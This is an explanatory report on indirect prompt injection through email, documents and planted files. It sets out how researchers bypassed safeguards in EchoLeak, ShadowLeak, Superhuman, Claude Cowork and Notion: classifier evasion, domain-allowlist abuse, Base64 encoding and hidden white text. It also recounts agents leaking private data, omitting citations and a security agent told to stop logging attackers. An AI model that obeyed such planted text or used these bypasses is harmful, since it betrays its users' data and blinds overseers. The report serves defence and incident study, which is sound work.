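# Recorded incidents and losses from prompt injection through email, documents and calendar invitations

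## How hidden instructions in a message reach an AI assistant

An AI assistant, or agent, is a product built on a language model that can read a person's data and use tools for them, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file, sending a message or adding a calendar entry. Much of what it reads comes from other people. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them a message, and strangers can also send calendar invitations and share documents. In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes instructions into a message, file or invitation, and the assistant carries them out while doing an ordinary task for its user. The planted instructions are called the payload.

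Researchers have made prompt injection work on many commercial products, but this does not show how often criminals have done so. There are four grades of evidence: a flaw shown by researchers, an attempt found in real mail, a hijack of a real user's assistant, and a loss of a stated amount. The mechanism is the same in each case and follows from how a language model takes in text.

### What the model receives

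When a user types "summarise my unread mail", the software around the model puts the developer's instructions before that sentence. These instructions cover what the product is for, which tools exist and what the model must not do. The model then produces a request to use the mail tool. The software runs the tool, adds the text of the unread messages to everything the model has received so far, and runs the model again on the combined text.

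He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on a defence against the attack, write this loop as a formula. At step $t$ the model picks its next action $A_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the history $H_t$:

$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$ terms are the earlier actions and the $O$ terms are whatever the tools returned. An outsider cannot change the task or the model, but can change one of the $O$ terms by sending an email. The same model then works from an altered history, although no part of the software has malfunctioned.

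The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the pieces as "glued together". Developers add labels to mark where the user's text and a tool's output begin, and AI companies train their models to follow those labels. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the intended order of priority: system, developer, user, then tool. The text of an email arrives as tool output, so the model should ignore any instruction in it that conflicts with the levels above. However, the model learns to do this from examples, and the software does not enforce it. When OpenAI gave a small model extra training in the ranking, its score on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, which still leaves some failures.

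In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role labels, which mark the source of a text, affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Style affected the scores more than the labels did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about the source of the text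 to 70% where it found the most. This is a correlation, and the method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot easily repeat it on the closed models behind commercial products.

Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on the task. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email from outside a company that asks for the release date of its next model. If the user wants a summary of new mail, the assistant only has to report the question. If the user wants replies, the question becomes a request to act on, and the assistant has to notice that its standing instructions forbid sharing project details with outsiders. A filter that removed every request from incoming mail would make the assistant useless for answering it.

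### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions, for instance to make a shop's chatbot ignore its rules. Early work on the subject assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system places instructions where an assistant will probably retrieve them. The user is then the victim, and the assistant acts with the user's permissions.

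Greshake and colleagues listed email to "personal assistant models" among the ways to deliver hidden instructions. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 that could read and send email and look up an address book, and showed that a planted message could make it forward the same message to the user's contacts, like a computer worm. The experiment used only prepared emails, and the assistant had no access to real systems. They also attacked Microsoft's live Bing Chat product by hiding instructions in their own web pages. Instructions that Bing Chat's filters normally caught in the chat window got through when they were hidden in a web page.

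Willison uses "jailbreaking" for any trick that gets a chatbot to say something it shouldn't, though many people now call this "prompt injection". He separates the two terms because developers who think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer tend to conclude that the problem is the model maker's responsibility, not theirs.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, took it from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form into these commands, so a visitor can type SQL and get the database to run it. Both attacks are possible because text meant as data can end up working as a command.

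David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts in his December 2025 NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the two attacks are similar. He still calls the comparison dangerous, because developers who treat them alike will expect a fix for prompt injection that may never come. SQL injection can be properly fixed with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and developers try to impose the distinction between instructions and data from outside.

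David C instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges gets a program with high privileges to use those privileges for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but he thinks language models are "inherently confusable", and that designers should therefore limit what a confused assistant can do, with safeguards that do not themselves depend on a language model. He has little faith in blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can always reword them. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for it. He writes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully solve the problem. His argument is not a proof, but it rests on how current models work, and training them to resist more attacks does not answer it.

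Other governments describe the risk in much the same way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives the example of a phishing email containing a malicious prompt, which could lead an agent that monitors the mailbox to download malware.

### An invented example

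Dana keeps the accounts of a small building firm and uses an assistant that can read, search and send her mail.

1. A stranger sends Dana an email that looks like a supplier's newsletter. Under the visible part is a paragraph in white letters on a white background. Dana's screen shows an empty space there, while the mail software passes the letters on like any others. The paragraph poses as a routine processing note for assistants and directs them to collect recent invoices from the mailbox and forward them to an outside address.
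2. The next morning Dana asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail.
3. The assistant fetches the unread messages. Their text, white paragraph included, joins Dana's request and the developer's instructions in the model's input.
4. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job, and its next action is a search of the mailbox for invoices. The software runs the search and adds the results to the input.
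5. The assistant emails the invoices to the stranger, and then gives Dana a perfectly normal summary.

Dana clicked on nothing and did nothing unusual, so security researchers would call this a zero-click attack. An attack using EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot cited in UT Austin teaching slides, also starts with a single email.

Step 4 is uncertain because language models do not give the same output every time, and many would ignore such a crude note. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a subtler email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, with the harmful step listed among ordinary tasks. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request. A payload therefore does not need white lettering if it looks enough like office correspondence.

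### Three conditions for data theft

Dana's assistant leaked her invoices because it had access to private data (her mailbox), took in untrusted content (the newsletter), and could send data out (by email). Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the theft requires all three.

If the assistant had no access to private data, say because it used a separate mailbox that held only public enquiries, the search in step 4 would find nothing worth stealing. If it read no untrusted content, only what Dana herself had written, the white paragraph would never enter the model's input. If it had no way to send data out, the model may still run the search, but the invoices would stay within Dana's own session. Private data and untrusted content are hard to remove from a mail assistant, because people mostly want it to read private mail from strangers. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*,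 considers the way out generally the easiest of the three to remove. Exfiltration means moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes a test of an agent with two non-malicious add-ons, one that reads an Outlook inbox and one that sends mail. A phishing email from a supposed business partner asked for audit-related messages, and the agent compiled them and sent them to the attacker. The researchers then uninstalled the sending add-on and repeated the test with the same user prompt and email, and the agent sent nothing. This is a single case, and it favoured the defence because the phishing email named the add-on that the researchers removed. An attacker who had planned a second route might have done better.

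Data can often leave by a second route, and these routes often don't look like sending. When an assistant displays an image from the web, the user's device requests it from an address, and that address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the server. Willison records a flaw of this kind in the mail product Superhuman in January 2026. The product allowed images from a Google domain that also accepts form entries, so a request to summarise recent mail led to the contents of dozens of other messages being submitted to an attacker's Google Form. In May 2026 he described a similar gap in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Its agents could send mail without approval only to the user's own inbox, but opening those messages could leak data through the images in them.

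Sometimes the user's task requires the assistant to send data out. If Dana asks it to reply to her mail, it must be able to send messages. He and colleagues point out that an attacker can then keep the same tool and change only its inputs, such as the recipient or the text, and that shortening the list of permitted tools does not prevent this. OpenAI addresses part of the problem by checking outgoing data. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

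### What remains possible without a way out

Hidden instructions can make an assistant mislead its user even if it cannot send anything. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results, and suggested that the same method could make a personal assistant hide chosen emails. Defences that watch for data leaks or suspicious tool use do not cover this. OpenAI says its link safeguards stop an agent from quietly leaking data through a web address but do not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. Attacks that work through text alone are explicitly outside the scope of the defence by He and colleagues.

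In Dana's case, the stranger would need a different paragraph, telling the assistant to say in its summary that a regular supplier has changed banks, give the new account number, and leave out the supplier's own email warning of fraud. The assistant would not search for or send anything. Dana would read the summary, which comes from a product she uses every day, and make the payment herself.

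## What counts as an incident

The email that Dana received could become public in several ways. Researchers might send a copy to their own account and show that the assistant forwards the invoices. Her mail provider might find the white paragraph while scanning for spam, before any assistant reads it. An investigator might prove from the assistant's logs that it followed the paragraph's instructions. Or the building firm might tell the police that it paid $30,000 into a false supplier's account. Journalists call all of these prompt injection attacks, though each is evidence of something different.

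### Four grades of evidence

A demonstrated flaw is an attack that researchers made work on a real product, with no known victim. The researchers have to name the product and show the planted text and what the assistant did after reading it. Their own write-up can be enough evidence, especially if others could repeat the test from it or the vendor confirms the flaw. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw disclosed in 2025, belongs here, and so does the attack by Greshake and colleagues on the live Bing Chat. The email worm by Greshake and colleagues does not, because it ran on a mock assistant that nobody used.

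An attempted attack is a payload that someone finds in real mail, files or web pages, with no evidence that an assistant acted on it. Finding one takes access to real traffic, so the sources are mostly mail providers, security companies and search engines, and occasionally a recipient who notices something odd. They have to produce the text and give some reason to think it isn't a researcher's test, which can be hard. Anyone who came across Greshake and colleagues' test pages in a scan would have had trouble telling them from a criminal's. An attempt shows that somebody thought the attack was worth trying, but it is weak evidence of whether the attack works.

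A successful hijack is a case outside research in which an assistant carried out planted instructions. The evidence has to connect a payload to an action. If Dana's invoices turn up for sale and the newsletter is in her mailbox, the assistant may have sent them, but a thief may equally have guessed her password. The assistant's logs can settle the matter if they show the payload entering the model's input and the strange action straight after it. The company that runs the assistant usually holds those logs, though sometimes the customer or the maker of a security product that monitors the agent has them, and everyone else mostly has to rely on what these parties report.

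A reported loss is harm from a successful hijack for which a named party or a public record gives an amount. The victim might publish the amount, or it might appear in a court filing or a regulator's notice. Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to document than most because the transfers are on a public ledger, as with the tokens taken in May 2026 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Dana's payment to the false supplier would be much harder to document because she made it herself. Her bank has a record of an ordinary transfer, and someone would have to work out why she trusted the account number.

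Many AI failures harm people without meeting any of these definitions. Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, told the French technology site Clubic about a transport company whose chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund. The customer went to court and won, but nobody had planted instructions for the chatbot. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes attackers who took over well-known accounts on Meta's platforms, including Sephora's, by asking Meta's customer service AI to change the contact email. The attackers typed their requests to the bot themselves, so this was direct injection.

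### What "in the wild" means

Security writers use "in the wild" for anything that happens outside a laboratory. The phrase excludes flaws that have only been demonstrated, but it covers both a payload in a spam folder and a theft. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company Forever Security claims to have seen an attack "play out in the wild" and stopped it before it did meaningful damage. Depending on how far the agent got, that could be an attempt or a hijack. It is not a loss, although a hurried reader might remember it as one.

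Other fields distinguish between these outcomes. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives an example from aviation, where a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, and becomes an accident if it burns someone. *1.10 Incident Tracking and Reporting*, a reporting scheme on a California state website, lets staff record an unsuccessful attack by entering the attacker, the action and the system involved, and leaving blank the field for what the attack compromised. News stories about prompt injection have no such field, so readers have to look in the text for what, if anything, was compromised.

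### The public records

The CVE catalogue is a list of software vulnerabilities. A typical entry is CVE-2026-2256, which Mynavi News' *AIエージェントフレームワーク「MS-Agent」に脆弱性、任意コマンド実行の恐れ* (2026) covered in March. It concerns MS-Agent, an open-source kit from the Chinese model community ModelScope for building agents. The kit lets an agent run commands on a computer and checks them against a list of forbidden patterns to block dangerous ones. Itamar Yochpaz, who found the flaw, got past the list by putting quotation marks inside a command's name. An attacker would still need the agent to write the command in that form, and Yochpaz argues that text planted in a document or web page could make it do so. He published working demonstration code. Mynavi News reported no attacks, and a flaw can get a CVE number without being used in one, so an entry like this shows at most that a flaw has been demonstrated.

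OWASP, a foundation that works on application security, ranks prompt injection first among generative AI risks, according to Clubic. Developers can use the ranking to decide which risks to worry about, but it isn't a record of incidents.

The AI Incident Database's editors read press reports and other public documents and write one entry per event, even when several reports cover it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. It requires a specific event and a harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true, which is why so many entries contain the word "reportedly".

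Editors normally leave out proof-of-concept demonstrations. They file a weakness that nobody has exploited as an "issue", so EchoLeak would be an issue unless someone used it against a real target. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discussed this category after a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue.

A failed attack can count as near harm if a real target came close to being harmed and something independent of the AI system prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't near harm. By the same reasoning, an assistant that reads injected instructions and ignores them has a safeguard that worked, so the event stays out of the database. That is sensible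 for an archive of harm, but it means the database can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed, because most of the failures are missing.

Counting entries is also a problem because editors may treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident, so one entry could represent one email or fifty thousand. Their preferred tags include "AI agent systems" and "AI coding assistants" but nothing for email assistants or prompt injection, so counting hijacks by email requires reading the entries. Atherton and McGregor also expect prominent companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented. They warn against treating a lack of records as evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents.

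The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news stories and classifies them automatically. Its entry *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* labels both the summary and the reasons for classing the theft as an incident "AI generated", and a disclaimer warns against reporting them as the OECD's official views. The summary values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, while the reasoning gives about $155,000 to $180,000. The AI Incident Database's entry on the same theft, *Incident 1556*, names a human editor, links to two articles and gives a value of about $200,000. Both entries rest on press coverage, so they are not two independent confirmations of the theft.

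### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security, which monitors AI agents on its customers' computers, published an account of an attack on one customer. The customer was using a coding agent, a tool that writes and runs code, in the Downloads folder. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, Forever stopped the agent as it was trying to install function-color, a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the same folder.

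Coding agents are built to follow the instructions developers leave in AGENTS.md files, whereas an assistant should treat an email as information. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) adds that Codex, the OpenAI agent the attacker targeted, follows these files only in a trusted folder, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The planted file was 13 KB long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, think the length and dull tone helped, since Codex refuses a short request to install a package.

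This narrowly counts as a successful hijack, because the agent had started following the file's instructions before Forever's software stopped it from outside. In the researchers' later tests, Codex changed its own settings before installing the package, so the customer's agent may have completed part of the instructions. Someone who requires the agent to carry out all of them would call it an attempt. No loss was reported, and the use of known malware leaves little doubt that the intent was malicious. Under the AI Incident Database's rules it looks like near harm, because the intervention was independent of the agent.

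The evidence for this case comes from Forever, which sells the product that detected it and did not name the customer. Clubic reports that the news site Bleeping Computer checked a demonstration in which a web page saves a harmless file to the Downloads folder without a click. This makes Forever's theory of how the file arrived plausible but doesn't confirm it. Nobody knew how the file had actually got there.

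Most of the numbers in the coverage come from the researchers' own tests and are evidence of a demonstrated flaw. Weizman and Samet report that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, but most of their tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. They also wrote a different file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway. About half the time, Claude Code made the change and began sending its traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Help Net Security keeps the two files separate, but TechRadar confused them and reported that the file on the customer's machine contained instructions to steal session tokens.

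Forever's data also suggest that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. This measures exposure, and one found file is no basis for estimating how many others there are. Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instructions file in its folder is working as designed. If so, the attack may never get a CVE number.

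### The agent that stopped logging

Merveille's other story in Clubic describes a more complete hijack. A company used AI agents to check its security logs for signs of attack. Every web request carries headers, which are short technical labels, and some of them accept free text. Attackers wrote an instruction in one of these fields telling the agent to log nothing from a certain address for the next ten minutes. The agent read the instruction in the logs, followed it and stopped recording the attackers' activity. When they had finished, another hidden message told it to return to normal.

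If this happened as told, it was a successful and obviously hostile hijack. It was not a reported loss, because Merveille put no figure on the harm and did not say what the attackers did in their ten minutes. The story gives no company name, date or product, and it reached the public second-hand through an executive whose firm owns Lakera, an AI security specialist. The agent had stopped logging the attackers, so whoever pieced the attack together must have had some other record, but the published version doesn't mention one. These gaps don't make the story false, and a victim would have good reasons to stay anonymous, but one man's account of someone else's incident is weaker evidence than a case with logs.

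### Alibaba Cloud's prompts

Of the three cases, this one is the best attested and the least like a crime. On 1 December 2026, a developer posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program for managing cloud services with typed commands, was returning instructions addressed to his AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the tool returned a 7,153-byte block instead of the normal answer to some queries. The block contained instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, the email address attached to the user's code, the public IP address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, operating instructions and permitted tools. The developer noted that his queries needed none of this information.

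He then tried to rule out tampering on his own machine. A separate program confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and he found no extra certificate on his Mac that would have let someone rewrite the traffic. The block also appeared when he used a different program, as long as the request included the official tool's exact identifying string. When he changed the string slightly, the responses returned to normal. These checks come from one person, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company's reply made that matter less.

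Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered its abuse controls, which blocked the requests and asked for details of the task's environment. It would use these details only to recognise malicious automation, according to the statement as reported in IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*. It promised to use such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop returning them as prompts. The Hacker News points out a weakness in the explanation about frequent calls, since a single request with the right identifying string was enough to bring the prompt back.

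This was an attempted attack. The text came from someone other than the agent's user and reached the agent as tool output, as an email does. ZengLeiPro sent nothing, no evidence has emerged that any other agent did, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

None of the four definitions requires intent to harm, though the company would presumably object to the word "attack". Leaving intent out is also practical, because whoever finds a payload can read its instructions but can rarely know why someone wrote them. If an agent discloses the agent's own instructions and the user's login name, the recipient's plans make little difference to the user. The AI Incident Database similarly includes accidental and negligent harm along with malicious harm.

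This report puts researchers' attacks in a separate grade because of consent. Researchers normally attack accounts and machines they control, whereas ZengLeiPro had not agreed to any test of his agent.

If the definition ignores intent, attempts will include many that have nothing to do with theft, and a rising count could reflect annoyed programmers as much as organised crime. Hackaday reports that the maintainers of jqwik, a software testing library, hid an instruction in its output for AI agents to delete all jqwik tests. They were retaliating against AI coding tools, and it is unclear whether any agent obeyed. This also counts as an attempted attack, so anyone counting attempts should record who planted each payload and what instruction it contained.

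## Flaws demonstrated through email and documents

Demonstrated flaws are the easiest of the four grades to study because the people who carried out the attacks also published them. Their reports usually describe the planted text, the user's request and how the data left, and often give the date of the fix. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to make flaws sound alarming. Still, when the maker of the affected product ships a fix, it more or less concedes that the flaw existed.

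Microsoft's Copilot was an early target. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a planted email could make Copilot look up other messages and hide their contents in a link using invisible characters. That attack required the user to click the link, but a year later the EchoLeak attack on Copilot did not.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw has the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, a repost of an article from The Hacker News.

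Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's material. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Although only employees can use it, anyone can add to what it searches by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs got such an email past four safeguards.

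Microsoft runs incoming text through classifiers, models trained to recognise prompt injection and block it before it reaches Copilot's language model. Aim Labs wrote its email as if the instructions were for the human recipient, never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot, and the email got past the classifiers. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of real attacks to train classifiers on, and admits that such an email is inherently hard to tell from ordinary office instructions.

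An email does nothing while it sits in the mailbox, so Aim Labs also had to get Copilot to retrieve it. Search systems of this type commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

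Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. An email about a single topic will be close only to questions about that topic, and the attacker does not know what the employee will ask. Aim Labs considered sending many copies of the text with random characters changed. A language model can still read such copies, but their embeddings move apart. On one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so the team couldn't tune the copies to it.

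They used a cruder method, writing one long email with each section presented as a guide to a staff matter, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeating the instructions in every section. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't say how often.

Once the email and the company's material were in the same input, the model followed the instruction to pick out the most sensitive information and attach it to a web address controlled by the attacker. Ravia considers this the core of the attack and calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it. It is another example of the confused deputy problem.

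The address still had to get past a filter that removes links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes these answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which allows a link's address to appear right beside the link text or on a separate line further down. The filter missed links with the address on a separate line. A user would still have had to click such a link, so Aim Labs used an image instead. Images use nearly the same notation, the filter had the same gap, and a browser requests images automatically.

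Another safeguard was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, which tells the browser which domains the page may load material from. The list for images did not include the attacker's server, but it did include several Microsoft domains. Aim Labs found a SharePoint service on one of them that would fetch content from an outside address, but only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service did the same without any invitation. The browser therefore sent its request to a permitted Microsoft domain, and Microsoft's server contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

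Copilot also normally cites the sources for its answers, which might have led the employee to the strange email. But the email asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the citations.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's input when it ran, including the chat history, any files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. This was less than everything the employee could open. The attack ran only when a question led Copilot to retrieve the email.

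Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia does not say which of the bypasses Microsoft closed. In its advisory, quoted in RedGem's repost, Microsoft says only that command injection in Copilot "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network".

Ravia writes that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected". This is Aim Labs' account of Microsoft's position, and Ravia does not describe how Microsoft checked. Elsewhere in the report he makes the weaker claim that Aim Labs "is not aware of any customers being impacted to date". How reliable the stronger claim is depends on what Microsoft could see in its records.

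The subtitle of *EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls this the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. The product was real and widely used, but nobody other than the exploit's discoverers has been reported to have used it.

### ShadowLeak and the agent's own browser

EchoLeak needed the employee's browser to request an image. Researchers at the security company Radware attacked Deep Research without using the employee's browser. Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail, and it opens web pages with a tool that runs on OpenAI's servers. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a planted email got Deep Research to open a web address that contained an employee's name and home address.

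Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the request, because it started inside OpenAI's systems. Radware also found no list of permitted domains like the one Copilot uses, so the data could go to any server.

Radware needed several attempts to get Deep Research to send personal data to an outside address. The agent refused a plain instruction, and refused again when the email presented this as the user's own wish. It treated the address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and learned the name of the one that opens pages. ChatGPT also displayed parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them see where an attempt had gone wrong.

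Naming the tool in the email worked some of the time, and adding an instruction to retry after failures worked more often, although the agent sometimes left out the personal data. Finally, Radware had the agent convert the data to Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as a string of characters, on the pretext that this would protect it, though anyone can reverse the encoding. Radware thinks this worked because the encoded data looked harmless to whatever checked the outgoing request. That is plausible, but Radware couldn't inspect the check from outside.

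Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many tests it ran. The restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced in 2026 looks like the same attack, but OpenAI gave a success rate of 50%. Both figures could be right, because Radware had several versions of the email and found that OpenAI's restrictions behaved inconsistently. The user's request in Radware's example also helped the attacker. The user asked the agent to check every source that could supply information about a new employee process, and the planted email provided one.

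Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory from 18 September, also states that OpenAI confirmed the flaw. Radware demonstrated the method only in Gmail, but expects it to work through shared files, chat messages and calendar invitations too.

### Trusted domains

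Copilot's image policy failed because one of its trusted domains would contact any outside address. PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI features in other firms' software, found similar gaps in several products.

In the Superhuman flaw that Willison recorded, the trusted domain was the one that hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a planted email, which the user never opened, that told the assistant to offer a feedback form about the quality of its search results. The assistant then displayed the address of the filled-in form as an image. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails this way, and parts of more than 40 in one answer. It had hidden its instructions in white text, but says the attack works just as well with visible text because the user doesn't have to open the email.

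Superhuman's mail assistant could also open any web address while searching for information, which gave it the same weakness as Deep Research. A related product, Superhuman Go, read the web page the user was viewing and could search a connected Gmail account. PromptArmor planted instructions on a review site and asked Superhuman Go to find something in the mailbox that would help answer bad reviews. The answer included a one-pixel image, and the request to load it sent a company's quarterly finances to the attacker's server.

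PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday and deployed a patch the next day. More findings and patches followed before the two companies publicly disclosed the flaws on 12 January 2026.

The Google Form method worked again a few months later on OpenAI's Codex. PromptArmor found that when a user asked Codex to sort through their email, the answer contained an image that submitted legal correspondence and financial plans to the attacker's form. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

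Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine that can reach only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which the user connected a folder of property documents and uploaded a Word file disguised as a "skill", a file of reusable instructions for the agent. The Word file contained a hidden instruction, in white one-point text with almost no line spacing, to upload the largest file Claude could find to Anthropic using the attacker's API key. Claude uploaded a loan estimate containing partial US social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval.

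Rehberger had already found this gap in the ordinary Claude chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but had not fixed the problem when it released Cowork as a research preview. PromptArmor published its attack two days after the release, and Willison (2026) described it on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic said it was updating the virtual machine (TechNadu, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

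PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, where a developer had uploaded a malicious integration guide, PromptArmor also got the larger Opus 4.5 to upload customer records. Because the tests differed, they don't show how much harder the larger model was to fool.

### Approval that came too late

Many products ask the user to confirm a risky step, and in two of these cases the confirmation did not stop the attack.

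Notion AI is an assistant built into the document product Notion. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a user who uploads a job applicant's résumé and asks the assistant to update a hiring tracker. The résumé, a PDF, contains instructions in one-point white text covered by a white image. Following these instructions, the assistant collects everything in the tracker, puts it into a web address, and inserts an image with that address into the tracker. Notion then asks the user whether to trust the outside site. By that time Notion has saved the edit and the user's browser has requested the image, so the salary expectations and interview notes have already been sent to the site, whichever button the user presses.

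Notion also uses a language model to scan uploaded documents and warn about malicious ones. PromptArmor says an attacker could trick this model too, but it did not focus on this because it was testing how data could be taken out. Its published attack is therefore weaker evidence about how malicious instructions get in. Four months earlier, *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* (Schneier, 2025) discussed a similar attack on Notion's newly released agents.

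PromptArmor reported the flaw to Notion on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, which handles such reports for software firms. HackerOne's staff closed the report five days later as "Not Applicable". Notion learned of the flaw only around the time PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January, and had a fix running that night.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can send its user emails and Teams messages without approval, and PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows how an attacker can exploit this. A poisoned skill file runs when the user asks for a recap of the week. The agent then looks up download links that work for anyone who has them and puts them into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. Once the user opens the message, the attacker can download the files.

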